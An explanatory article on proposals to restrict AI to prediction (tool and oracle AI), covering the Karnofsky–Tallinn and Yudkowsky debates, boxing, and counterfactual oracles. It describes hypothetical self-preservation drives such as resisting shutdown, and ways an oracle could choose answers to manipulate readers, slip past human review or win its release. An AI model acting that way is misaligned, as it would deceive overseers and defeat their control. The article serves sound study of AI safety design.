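# Restricting AI to prediction: systems that map inputs to outputs and cannot act

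## The proposal and the argument that it is safe

Restricting AI to prediction is a proposal for avoiding catastrophe from artificial intelligence. Developers would build only systems that turn an input into an output, such as a probability or a ranking, and people would read the output and take every action themselves. Supporters argue that such a system has no goals and no means of pursuing any, so it cannot get out of control however capable it becomes. Versions of the idea have circulated since at least 2011. They include tool AI, which computes and displays options for a person who decides what to do, and oracle AI, which may have goals but can only answer questions.

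*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern Branwen, 2016, since revised) describes the proposal in order to criticise it. Developers would train the system using only supervised and unsupervised learning, two ways of fitting a program to data, and give it no robotic arms or other means of acting directly on the world. People would put many questions to the trained system, review its answers and carry out the ones they accept. Branwen argues that such tools will lose out to agents, which are systems that choose actions based on their predicted outcomes.

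### Fitting a function to examples

Branwen's example is a drug classifier. Chemists collect a large set of chemical structures and label each one by whether it proved to be a useful drug in humans. A program with many adjustable internal numbers, called parameters, takes in a structure and returns a probability between 0 and 1 that the molecule is useful. At first these probabilities are uninformative. A training procedure computes a loss, which measures how far the probabilities are from the labels, then shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. Afterwards the chemists enter a molecule that nobody has tried, and the program returns, say, 0.3. Doctors decide whether that is promising enough for a clinical trial, and after the trial they decide whether to give the drug to patients.

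The trained program is a function approximator: it computes an output from an input, and training has fitted it so that its outputs match examples. Because the examples come with the right answers, this is supervised learning. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for physicists, write the ideal version of the task as a choice of the function with the lowest expected loss:

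$$f^{*}=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,\mathcal{L}(y,f(x))$$

Here *x* is an input (a molecule), *y* is the right answer (1 for useful, 0 for not), *p* is the distribution these pairs come from, 𝓛 is the loss, 𝓕 is the family of functions that training selects from, and 𝔼 is the average over *p*. Nobody knows *p*, so in practice people minimise the average loss over the examples they have and hope that the result carries over to new ones.

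For yes-or-no questions, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the function gave to the right answer. A function that gave 0.9 to a molecule that worked has a loss of about 0.11 on that example, and one that gave 0.1 has a loss of about 2.30. If 30 percent of molecules with certain features prove useful, and the function returns *q* for all of them, its expected loss is −0.3 ln *q* − 0.7 ln(1 − *q*). This is smallest where 0.3/*q* = 0.7/(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 0.3. Duarte and colleagues give the general result that the function with the lowest expected loss returns the true probability of the label given the input. A function that returned 0.5 for these molecules, and so made a trial more likely, would have an expected loss of 0.69 instead of 0.61. Much of the proposal's appeal is that shading an answer for its effect on the reader increases the loss in training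 and brings no offsetting benefit.

The result holds for the distribution behind the training data, which may differ from the one the doctors face. If half the molecules in the chemists' training set are useful but only one in a thousand real candidates is, the system will give a molecule with no distinguishing features a probability of 0.5 when the correct figure is 0.001. This error is serious, but it comes from the difference between the two distributions and doesn't suggest that the system has a purpose.

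Unsupervised learning fits a model to data without labels. It includes hiding part of the data and training the model to fill it in, which is also called self-supervised learning. In an example from Duarte and colleagues' chapter, the model has to supply the missing word "spiral" in a sentence about the Milky Way. Other models learn to predict the next word of a text. The proposal therefore covers far more than narrow classifiers, since a model that predicts text can learn much of what people have written down.

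What the proposal leaves out is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what follows from its actions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, set the two side by side. Their formula for "learning from data" is the one above. For "learning from experience" the learner instead chooses a policy π, a rule that picks an action for each observation, so as to make a reward *R* high:

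$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\bar{s}\sim P_{\pi}}\,R(\bar{s})$$

The symbol $\bar{s}$ stands for a whole sequence of states and actions, and Π for the available policies. The distribution *p* in the first formula stays the same whichever function the procedure picks, but $P_{\pi}$ in the second depends on the policy, so the learner can raise its score by changing what happens in the world.

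A policy is also a function from inputs to outputs. A chess program that takes in a position and returns a move fits that description as well as the drug classifier does. So the input-output form doesn't make a system safe by itself. Any safety has to come from what the training rewards and what people connect to the output.

### The danger that the proposal answers

The proposal responds to a worry about agents that try to score highly on a utility function, which rates states of the world. Designers may easily write down the wrong function. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives every living person tumours because that is the quickest way to run the trials. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a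 more everyday example. A company rewards its self-driving cars for avoiding accidents, keeping close to the legal speed and driving smoothly, but forgets to reward them for carrying passengers. The cars score very well by stopping, waiting for their passengers to get out, locking the doors and driving along the highway empty.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that people should not count on being able to switch off a system with a badly chosen goal. The paper describes drives, which are tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the same paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so shutdown scores badly by its utility function and it acts to prevent shutdown. It also protects its utility function,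 because a changed function would direct its future actions to some other end. Faster software, more energy and more computing power would all improve its later games, so it has reason to rewrite itself and to take resources from others. These are instrumental drives, aims that nobody programmed but that help with almost any goal.

Omohundro also gives a reason to expect advanced systems to have utility functions. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending money and never ending up better off. According to the expected utility theorem in economics, an agent avoids this sort of loss only if it behaves as if it were maximising a utility function. Omohundro argues that a system able to inspect and improve itself would remove such weaknesses and so come to resemble the economist's rational agent.

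In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) put the argument in the form that later writers mostly use. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, including calculating the digits of pi forever. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, improving one's cognition, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest final goal can lead an agent to pursue them. An agent that had to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, if it had no better use for those resources.

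Both parts of the problem, the goal and the drives, get worse as a system becomes more capable. A strong system with Russell's goal might give everyone cancer, which a weak one could not do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that however many "obvious" terms designers put into a reward, a powerful enough optimiser will find a solution they did not anticipate. If the orthogonality thesis is right, greater intelligence does not correct the goal. As for the drives, Bostrom points out that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons and act on them.

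How far this supports the argument for catastrophe is disputed. Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim. Money would help with most of Thorstad's own goals, for example, but Thorstad does not rob banks to get it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Thorstad also asked a language model about Russell's plan, and the model rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons. This is fairly weak evidence, since a model's answer about a plan may not predict what it would do as an agent. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews tests in which current AI agents did show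 self-preserving behaviour, though in scenarios that researchers had built to provoke it.

The proposal does not depend on who is right, because both the case for the drives and Thorstad's reply are about agents with goals. Bostrom derives self-preservation by first supposing a final goal "that extends some way into the future". The drug classifier's loss on one molecule depends only on one number and one label, so nothing that happens later can improve it.

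### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument that a pure predictor is safe needs five premises.

- The training premise: developers fit the system to fixed data, so nothing in training rewards effects on the world.
- The goal premise: a system fitted in this way has no goals, and so no instrumental drives.
- The channel premise: the system affects the world only through answers that people read.
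- The review premise: people can recognise and reject a harmful answer.
- The restraint premise: developers and users keep the system restricted to prediction.

Branwen's description contains all of them except the restraint premise, which has to hold if the others are to make any difference.

In the training premise, "fixed" has to mean that the distribution behind the data does not respond to the system's outputs, not just that the data are stored in a file. A drug classifier's score of 0.3 does not change whether a molecule works, which depends on chemistry and physiology. But if the hospital retrains the classifier every year on the results of trials that the classifier helped to select, its past answers shape its future data, and someone has to show that this does no harm. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a clearer violation, in which the premise holds when a company releases a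 chatbot trained on text, but stops holding after that because the company keeps training the chatbot by reinforcement on its conversations with users.

The goal premise relies on an inference from how developers trained a system to what the system is, and that inference is hard to justify in general. The training loss depends on how the outputs compare with the right answers, not on the computation that produced them. Duarte and colleagues note that very large networks can have many different parameter settings that bring the training loss to zero, and that the details of the optimisation procedure determine which one training finds. These settings give the same outputs on the training examples but may give different outputs elsewhere. The premise is true only if the setting that training finds contains no inner goal-seeker, a part of the model that pursues a goal nobody specified (called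 a mesa-optimiser in the literature). Branwen raises the related worry that a very capable tool would need its own search and planning processes, and that these might produce instrumental drives. In a later note, Branwen recalls regarding this as mostly theoretical until it emerged that GPT-3, a text predictor from OpenAI, could imitate agents after training on prediction alone.

The premise also requires a definition of "goal". Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the term tool AI, observes in a passage Branwen quotes that one can fit a utility function to any set of actions. If that were enough for having a goal, even a thermostat would have one, and the premise would be false of every system. The premise is more useful if it means that the system does not select its outputs because of the outcomes it expects them to cause. A program can meet this condition and still represent goals in great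 detail, as it must to predict what the characters in a novel will do next.

Whether the channel premise holds depends on what reads the system's output, as well as on leaving off hardware such as a robotic arm. If a laboratory writes a script that orders every compound scoring above 0.8, the score triggers an action, even though the classifier is the same as before. The premise is therefore partly about the organisation around the system. It also cannot rule out all influence, because nobody would build a predictor whose answers changed nothing. Even when the premise holds perfectly, the system influences the world through the people who act on its answers, so safety depends on their judgement.

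The review premise is easier to satisfy for some questions than for others. Drug candidates are close to the best case, because a clinical trial tests the molecule independently of the classifier and before most patients are exposed to it. Many other answers have no such test, or none faster than acting on the answer and waiting to see what happens. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a chatbot that is rewarded for making people happy and learns to make its users slowly less intelligent. An observer might read any number of its pleasant conversations and notice nothing for a generation, whereas anyone who saw the empty cars on the highway would know at once that something had gone wrong. Branwen adds that people check a system less as they come to trust it, so the premise can weaken as the system succeeds.

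The restraint premise concerns only how people behave. It has to hold for every developer with a sufficiently capable predictor, and every user who might connect one to something that acts, for as long as such systems exist. Branwen expects it to fail, and calls the use of tools in a world with agents a "highly unstable equilibrium".

### Two meanings of boxing

Branwen treats tool AI and oracle AI as variations on a "limiting or boxing theme". Boxing means limiting the ways an AI system can affect the outside world. This can be done by containing a system that already has goals, which the channel and review premises cover, or by training a system that never acquires any, as the training and goal premises require. Karnofsky meant the second approach when he wrote that a tool is not "trapped", because it has no motivations that a trap could frustrate.

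Containment relies on a barrier that the system may have reason to get past. Omohundro warned in the 2008 talk that if changing itself would serve a system's goals, it will treat barriers against doing so "as problems to solve". A barrier that holds against one system may therefore not hold against a more capable one, and developers have to make the case for safety again each time. A system with no goals has no reason to get past the barrier, however capable it is, so reviewers only have to catch mistakes. A reviewer who can spot a miscalibrated drug score may be unable to catch an answer chosen to get past review.

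The ideas also need different kinds of evidence. Engineers can list the connections between a computer and the outside world and check each one. To find out whether a trained network has goals, they would have to understand millions or billions of parameters that no one wrote by hand, and they can't tell from a low loss on the training data.

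## Google Maps as a model for general AI

Holden Karnofsky worked out the idea of tool AI while assessing the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a charity that hoped to make advanced AI safe by giving it the right utility function. In 2011 he helped run GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which people had repeatedly asked about the institute. He discussed the institute by phone on 10 May 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported it, and they continued arguing by email until 24 June. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the exchange as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. Karnofsky (2012) gave a fuller statement on 11 May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute.

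### A program that only reports

On the phone, Karnofsky argued that if people can build a computer that calculates how the world would respond to different actions, they can also have it report the results and do nothing else. Tallinn worried that a powerful system might turn the whole planet into computing hardware just to produce or check an answer. Karnofsky replied by email that computers overtook people at arithmetic almost overnight by running procedures people already understood on faster, more reliable hardware. He argued that if researchers came to understand prediction equally well, a computer could overtake people at that too, without rewriting its own code or acquiring anything.

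On 18 May Karnofsky wrote out a short program for what the two now called a "Google Maps AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work.) The program turns the user's request into a utility function *U*. It then goes through a set *A* of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data *D*, and keeps the action with the best outcome:

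$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in A}\ U\big(\mathrm{pred}(a,D)\big)$$

Finally, it reports *a*\* through an interface like Google Maps's, which breaks the action into parts and displays the predictions for different times and conditions. Karnofsky thought only the prediction function, pred, would need abilities beyond those of existing people and computers.

That function worried Tallinn, who later called it "a rug" with every potential problem underneath. He asked what the program would do with a hard question, such as whether P equals NP (roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check), and what would stop it from doing damage while it worked on the answer. Karnofsky's main reply was that comparing actions requires estimating their consequences without performing them, as people do when they think something over. This reply addresses the actions being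 compared, but not the resources used to compare them, which were Tallinn's concern.

Tallinn also pointed out that the reporter could easily be turned into an agent. A "master" program could repeatedly ask it for the best next step and carry each one out. In Tallinn's example, the program asks which packets to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky conceded that such a loop would probably work. Even without one, he wrote, the system would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He feared a person using it to take control of the world more than an accident with a loop. He thought it safe in the hands of a well-meaning user who accepted checks from other people. He was therefore confident in the goal premise, but the restraint premise depended on human prudence.

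### Displaying the answer or carrying it out

The 2012 critique reduces the idea to two steps. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter *P*, given an existing data set *D*. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the action, its likely effects along the way and the alternatives that also score well.

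Suppose a driver wants to reach an airport. *P* is higher the sooner she arrives, and *D* holds the road map and current traffic. The calculation finds a country lane that takes 33 minutes, a motorway that takes 38 and a route through the town centre that takes 41. The tool draws the lane on a screen and lists the other two routes beneath it. The driver remembers that the lane crosses a ford and that it has rained all week, so she takes the motorway. The agent version runs the same calculation and drives the car down the lane. Both programs make the same mistake because *D* does not include the depth of the water, but the tool gives the driver a chance to correct it. She could also overrule the tool for a reason missing from *P*, such as a dislike of narrow roads.

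Karnofsky calls it a category error to describe the tool as "wanting" something. The calculation finds the fastest route, which is a fact about roads and traffic. Finding that route doesn't speed anyone up, just as finding the largest number in a list doesn't make any number larger. The display then shows the result in a set format. Neither step instructs the program to make *P* high, and the two combined don't either, whereas the agent's two steps together do. The tool may misread a question and rank the wrong route first, but it has no incentive to trick the driver, because it doesn't score the display by what she does next.

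Karnofsky's tool does more than the drug classifier, since it searches through actions and recommends one. He expected it to have no goals because programmers could write the calculation and the execution as separate steps and leave out the execution, whereas the argument about the classifier relies on what training rewards. He observed that nearly all existing software allows this separation and suspected that general intelligence would too, though he was "not highly confident".

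The critique also answers some objections Karnofsky had heard. One was that a tool would have to act to gather data. He replies that it takes *D* as fixed and, where more data would help, displays a proposal for collecting them. Over time people could let it skip review for kinds of proposal that had worked as intended, though each such step would make it slightly more of an agent. Another objection was that AI would become powerful by rewriting itself, and so end up as an agent. Karnofsky answers that programmers could stop the process after a set number of rounds and extract a better tool. His answer is weaker on the objection that developers will build agents to outrun their rivals. He argues that such developers would ignore the institute's theories too, and that security measures are needed to stop them. This is a fair point against the institute's plan, but in making it he concedes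 that the restraint premise needs enforcement.

### A machine with no goal beyond the right answer

The AI developer Eray Özkural put the case more strongly two years later in *Godseed* (2014). *Godseed* rejects the assumption that AI must be an agent, and mentions work on a general program that is completely "passive" yet has all the intelligence an agent can have. Özkural describes a question-answering machine that learns and solves the problems people pose, but has no will and no goals "apart from giving the correct answer to a problem". Özkural's example is a classifier that determines whether a mushroom is edible or poisonous from its attributes.

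Özkural adds that Omohundro's analysis of instrumental drives applies only to autonomous agents with open-ended goals, so the simplest way to avoid the drives is to avoid autonomy. This point is correct but limited. Karnofsky had similarly complained that Omohundro's paper assumes an AI will be an agent and so can't show that it must be one.

The words "apart from" are ambiguous, however. Giving the correct answer may be the standard by which people judge the machine, or an outcome that the machine chooses its steps to bring about. The difference has no practical effect for mushrooms, but it could for a question like P versus NP, because a system that chose its steps to reach the correct answer would have a use for more computing power. Tallinn had raised this point in 2011, when he gave an oracle that maximises the probability of its answer being true as an example of a system with an implicit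 goal.

Özkural dismisses as science fiction the worry that a politician might ask how to win an election and receive a plan that ends humanity. The paper gives little argument for this, and the mushroom classifier doesn't support the dismissal, because it outputs labels rather than plans that people could carry out. Karnofsky took the danger from users much more seriously.

### Yudkowsky's reply

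Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered the critique within months. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, makes four points about what he calls a planning oracle:

- Building one safely would take mostly the same skills and insights as building a safe agent, so the institute's work would not be wasted.
- The design has hidden dangers, which appear when someone replaces the English description with mathematics.
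- Tool AI is not so obvious a solution that the institute was negligent in failing to discuss it.
- Choosing between such designs is a job for full-time specialists.

Yudkowsky argues that tools were not the obvious solution by listing software that acts without human approval. Computers reallocate their memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that make suggestions because they deal with those directly. These examples are good evidence against Karnofsky's view that software naturally takes the form of a tool, and they make the restraint premise seem less secure.

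The dangers begin with how the program searches for a plan. Karnofsky's program goes through every possible action, but Google Maps does not check every route. Yudkowsky would design Google Maps around a method such as A\*, which uses estimates of the remaining distance to avoid examining most routes. Faster versions guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best one. The resulting plan then depends on which plans the search method can easily reach, as well as on the utility function.

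A program can predict exactly where any sequence of moves on a Rubik's Cube leads, but finding a solution can still be very hard. There are 18 possible turns at each step, so there are about 10²⁵ sequences of 20 turns. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 400 million years. By Yudkowsky's account, people took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. Their innate planning ability was not enough, so they studied the structure of the puzzle and wrote programs that search in a different and better way. Karnofsky had imagined the human method of prediction running on faster hardware, which leaves out how people arrive at their best plans. Yudkowsky argues that a system that finds better solutions than people have must be able to do original computer science and write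 its own programs.

The example is about ability and doesn't show that such a system would have goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky notes that people did all this without modifying themselves. But research involves choosing what to try next based on what one expects to learn. A system that does this selects actions by their expected outcomes, at least inside the computer, which makes it harder to distinguish calculating from acting. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a forum post that reprints this part of the critique, includes an older remark by Yudkowsky that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Karnofsky found the remark vague and objected that Yudkowsky had ignored the many existing programs that run as tools.

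Explaining the plan is harder still. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, its full reason is a tree of billions of possible move sequences, which nobody can read. Suppose the designers therefore ask for explanations that people will understand. The program now has to pick its message by the effect on the reader:

$$m^{*}=\arg\max_{m\in M}\ V\big(\mathrm{pred}(\text{the user reads } m,\ D)\big)$$

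*M* is the set of possible messages, and *V* scores the outcome the program predicts after the user reads one. Such a program has a goal in the sense the goal premise rules out. If *V* rewards good results, the program may report something false because it predicts that the user's response will score well. Rewarding accurate beliefs causes other problems. In an example Yudkowsky takes from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that death is near and certain. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the forecast correct and eliminates the disease at no cost.

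A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* found the same ambiguity in the prediction function. It might predict what happens if people carry out an action, or what happens if the program outputs that action. In the first case, the country lane scores 33 minutes. In the second, the program may predict that the driver will reject the lane, and it can improve the score by making the lane look more attractive than it is. Karnofsky's argument depends on the first reading. Programmers can build that reading into a program whose steps they design themselves, but it would be much harder to confirm that a trained network follows it.

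### What a short summary leaves out

A tool's summary of a plan can leave out the most important harm, even if the tool never considers how the summary will affect the reader. *Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) points out that an efficient plan that kills all humans would be a long series of instructions, such as to fund one laboratory, email a certain politician or type a string of commands, and would not state that outcome. People would rely on the summary to learn what the instructions would do together, and a summary written to a badly chosen standard could describe a plan that kills everyone as one that cures everyone. People could not choose the standard by comparing sample summaries, because they would not know what the plans behind them did. They could practise on toy problems, but the results might not carry over to plans affecting the whole future of humanity.

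One example in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply is a program that proposes freeing up a great deal of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collections. Its summary of the plan will mention the music only if the program has some way to detect that people value it. Reporting every changed file would bury the music among files that nobody cares about, and a list of every effect would never end. Choosing which effects to report requires knowledge of what people care about, which the designers of a safe agent would also need. The driver was safe from the ford because she already knew about it, but people could not have found the plans at issue here themselves.

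A tool still has advantages over an agent. Karnofsky wanted people to be able to ask how a plan would affect any particular thing, which helps with the harms that someone thinks to ask about. People can also stop partway through a plan. Armstrong grants that if a plan told people to kill a list of named individuals, they would grow suspicious after the first two and abandon it. But he argues that a program that rates plans by their results will give low scores to plans that people would abandon, and higher scores to plans that they never want to stop, or want to stop only when it is too late. To do this, the program must predict how people will behave while they carry out the plan, which any good predictor of large human projects would have to do.

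### How much of the space of tools the reply covers

Karnofsky tried to make the argument more exact in the comments. He proposed running an approximation of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an agent that maximises reward, as a tool. The program would calculate the best policy, print it in readable form by a fixed method and answer questions about it. People would revise the program until its policy looked safe, and only then carry it out themselves. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI's formula rates only the data arriving at its inputs, so it can't express a goal about the outside world. He also saw no way for a fixed method to translate AIXI's internal models for people, because those models may take any form.

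Karnofsky replied that ordinary developers overcome problems like these all the time. He said he could not understand Google Maps' raw calculations but could check the result on the route map. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar competition, a blend of 107 algorithms whose film recommendations would be much harder to explain. He also objected to arguing from a favourite comparison, which he called "reference class tennis", because everyone in the debate has a different favourite. Karnofsky guessed that the Netflix team had good ways of seeing why their system made its recommendations, though neither he nor Yudkowsky had looked into it.

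Other readers complained that Yudkowsky had considered only some kinds of tools. Google Maps is useful, they argued, even though it does not model its user or do research. They said he had shown that one extraordinarily powerful kind of planner might be dangerous, and had then dismissed every weaker kind too. A commenter on *Tools versus agents* likewise suspected that Karnofsky had in mind something more transparent and less powerful than Armstrong assumed. Another proposed a theorem prover that has information only about some axioms, a statement to settle, its computing environment and its own code, and that resets after every problem. This would be too little to work out anything useful about the outside world.

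The complaint is correct, since danger in the most powerful tools is not evidence that weaker ones are dangerous. But it supports a smaller claim than Karnofsky's. His emails to Tallinn describe a system "intelligent enough to create all-powerful weapons, cure every disease", and the Rubik's Cube argument is about systems of that sort. The complaint doesn't show how useful weaker tools can be, or whether they would be useful enough to keep people from building stronger ones.

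### Definitions and mechanisms

Parts of this dispute are about words. Two people could agree on a program's code and on everything it will ever do, yet disagree about whether it "wants" the maximum it calculates, whether giving correct answers counts as a goal, or whether a tool AI is a kind of oracle AI. Karnofsky's charge of a category error is also about words if it concerns only the word "wanting". But his claim that the display will not be deceptive is a prediction about behaviour, and its truth depends on how the program produces the display.

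The disagreements that affect safety are about how capable systems work, and no choice of definitions would settle them. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed about whether a system could out-plan people without doing its own research, and whether it could explain its plans without choosing its words for their effect. They also disagreed about how easily developers could see inside a powerful program and keep its calculations separate from its actions.

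At the end of the 2011 exchange, Karnofsky thought he and Tallinn disagreed mainly about philosophy and how people would use AI, and less about computer science. But when he later gave the tool-agent distinction less weight, some of his reasons were technical. Karnofsky (2016) announced his new view of the risks from AI in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains his reasons. He had once thought it unlikely that agents would be easier to build than tools, or that developers would struggle to make their algorithms transparent. Progress in deep learning (training large neural networks) and reinforcement learning changed his mind on both. He had also seen no AI researchers use his distinction when they responded to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though this is weaker evidence. He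 still saw some potential in the tool approach, but thought it more likely than before to be infeasible.

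## Oracle AI: a system that only answers questions

An oracle may have goals, whereas Karnofsky hoped a tool would have none. An oracle's designers try to limit the harm it could do by allowing it only to answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed this design in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). The paper is about systems that could answer questions on any subject better than people can, rather than narrow oracles such as pocket calculators. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, identifies it as the main paper on the topic.

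The three authors reason that designers who can't be sure of a powerful system's motives can at least take away most of its means of acting. An oracle with a harmful goal would have no machinery or bank account, so it would need people to act for it. They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. They judge physical barriers insufficient on their own and find gaps in the methods they examined for giving the system harmless motives.

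The design therefore relies on the channel and review premises and not on the goal premise. One reason is Yudkowsky's older remark that an AI needs goals in order to decide how to think. In a passage reprinted in *Superintelligence 15*, he gives the example of someone who is asked the time and answers "7:30". She doesn't seem to be pursuing anything, but she had to look at a watch, which she had bought with money, and many years of purposeful activity had trained the brain that produced the answer. Yudkowsky infers that a system able to answer very hard questions must likewise plan how to gather and process information. Such planning need not involve goals about the outside world, but a cautious designer might assume that it does.

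### How an answer can serve a goal

If an oracle selects its answers for their consequences, choosing an answer is as much an action as choosing a chess move, because each possible answer leads the reader to do something different. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, observe that this problem remains even if the barriers around the system are perfect. In their summary of the 2012 paper, the concern is that a sufficiently skilled oracle might persuade its controllers to give it more control, or give answers whose effects eventually lead to its release.

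The goal behind such an answer could be ordinary. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that a system's reward often depends on what people do, and that a system that can easily influence people will then often have an incentive to change them. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that even a goal of accuracy can have this effect, because an oracle that aims to be as accurate as possible over all the questions people will ever ask has a reason to steer people towards asking easier ones.

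An oracle could also make the world easier to predict. Suppose it forecasts whether an event will happen, and its penalty is the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If the true probability is *p*, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of *p*(1 − *p*). Now suppose a forecast of 50 percent would leave the probability at 50 percent, while a forecast of 90 percent would prompt readers to act in ways that raise it to 90 percent. Both forecasts would be accurate, but their expected penalties would be 0.25 and 0.09. An oracle that minimizes its expected penalty will choose the 90 percent forecast, whether or not the event is good for anyone. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) treats this incentive as undesirable even when the forecasts are roughly accurate.

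An oracle that ignored the consequences of its answers would have none of these incentives, but it would also be less helpful. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky asks whether an oracle thinks about those consequences, and whether it cares about them as its users do. If it doesn't, it has no reason to warn users that acting on a correct answer would cause harm.

### Simple goals and changing concepts

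Bostrom thought that an oracle might be easier to motivate safely than a freely acting system because its final goal could be fairly simple. Designers would want it to give truthful, non-manipulative answers and otherwise affect the world as little as possible. They might limit it to a stored copy of the internet and a fixed number of computing steps. To remove any incentive to seek easier questions, they could give it one question at a time, have it shut down after answering, and reset it before the next question.

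These rules depend on terms such as "impact" and "designated resources", which designers would define using the objects they believe exist. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent system might discover that some of today's categories are mistaken. Chemists made a similar discovery about phlogiston, a substance they once thought was released by burning. After such a discovery, a rule against releasing phlogiston might forbid nothing, or it might still forbid fires, depending on how the system interpreted the term. Designers would need a way to preserve their intended meaning. The problem is speculative, and it affects limits written into the system's goals more than limits enforced by external hardware, such as a cut-off after ten minutes.

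Bostrom also observed that people could use an oracle they did not trust if they asked questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. A mathematical proof may take extraordinary insight to discover, yet a simple mechanical procedure can verify each step. When checking every answer would take too much work, people could check a random sample. If a tenth of the answers were wrong, 50 randomly chosen answers would all be right only about once in 200 attempts, so a sample with no errors is good evidence that fewer than a tenth are wrong. But this works only for questions that people can check, so it suits proofs much better than, say, advice on economic policy. Bostrom noted that an untrustworthy oracle might answer the checkable questions correctly and others incorrectly.

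Limiting an AI to answering questions does not restrain the person asking them. Bostrom thought that even a perfectly truthful oracle would give its operator immense power. The operator could ask for step-by-step instructions for almost any project, or for the source code of a system that acts by itself.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried to remove the oracle's incentive to influence its readers. They begin with a deliberately pessimistic model in which at least one possible answer would lead to the oracle's release, which brings the highest possible reward. A capable oracle that maximises reward will give that answer. They therefore change the reward so that the oracle no longer benefits from giving it, rather than look for a stronger barrier.

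In their counterfactual oracle, people ask about a quantity *F* that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit. The oracle produces an answer *o*, and a random draw decides what happens to it. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, an event called an erasure and written *E*. An automatic process then waits for the true value of *F* and scores the answer. The reward is

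$$R=I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of *F*. An example is $-(F-o)^2$. The expected reward is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=P(E)\ \mathbb{E}\big[S(F,o)\mid E\big]$$

The oracle can earn a reward only when *E* happens, and in those cases nobody reads its answer, so the answer can't affect *F*. Its best answer is therefore the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody sees the forecast. An answer that led to the oracle's release would gain it nothing, because its reward would already be zero by the time anyone read the answer.

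Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with 26 fictional companies. If people read the oracle's forecast for a company, the company earns 70 percent of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60 percent of the forecast figure. Take a company that would earn 6 if nobody read a forecast. If the oracle forecasts 6 and people read it, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An oracle scored on what happens after people read its forecast would score better by forecasting 10.5, because that forecast would cause the company to earn 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The table compares the two answers, assuming that the counterfactual oracle's random draw erases one answer in a hundred.

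| Forecast | Profit if people read it | Expected reward if people read every forecast | Expected reward with erasures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 7.8 | −3.24 | 0 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | −0.20 |

The counterfactual oracle does best by answering 6. In their experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network only on cases where its answer was erased. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the cases where people read its answer, because the companies then earned 30 percent more than it had forecast. The experiment confirms the arithmetic but does not test a system clever enough to look for a way around the design.

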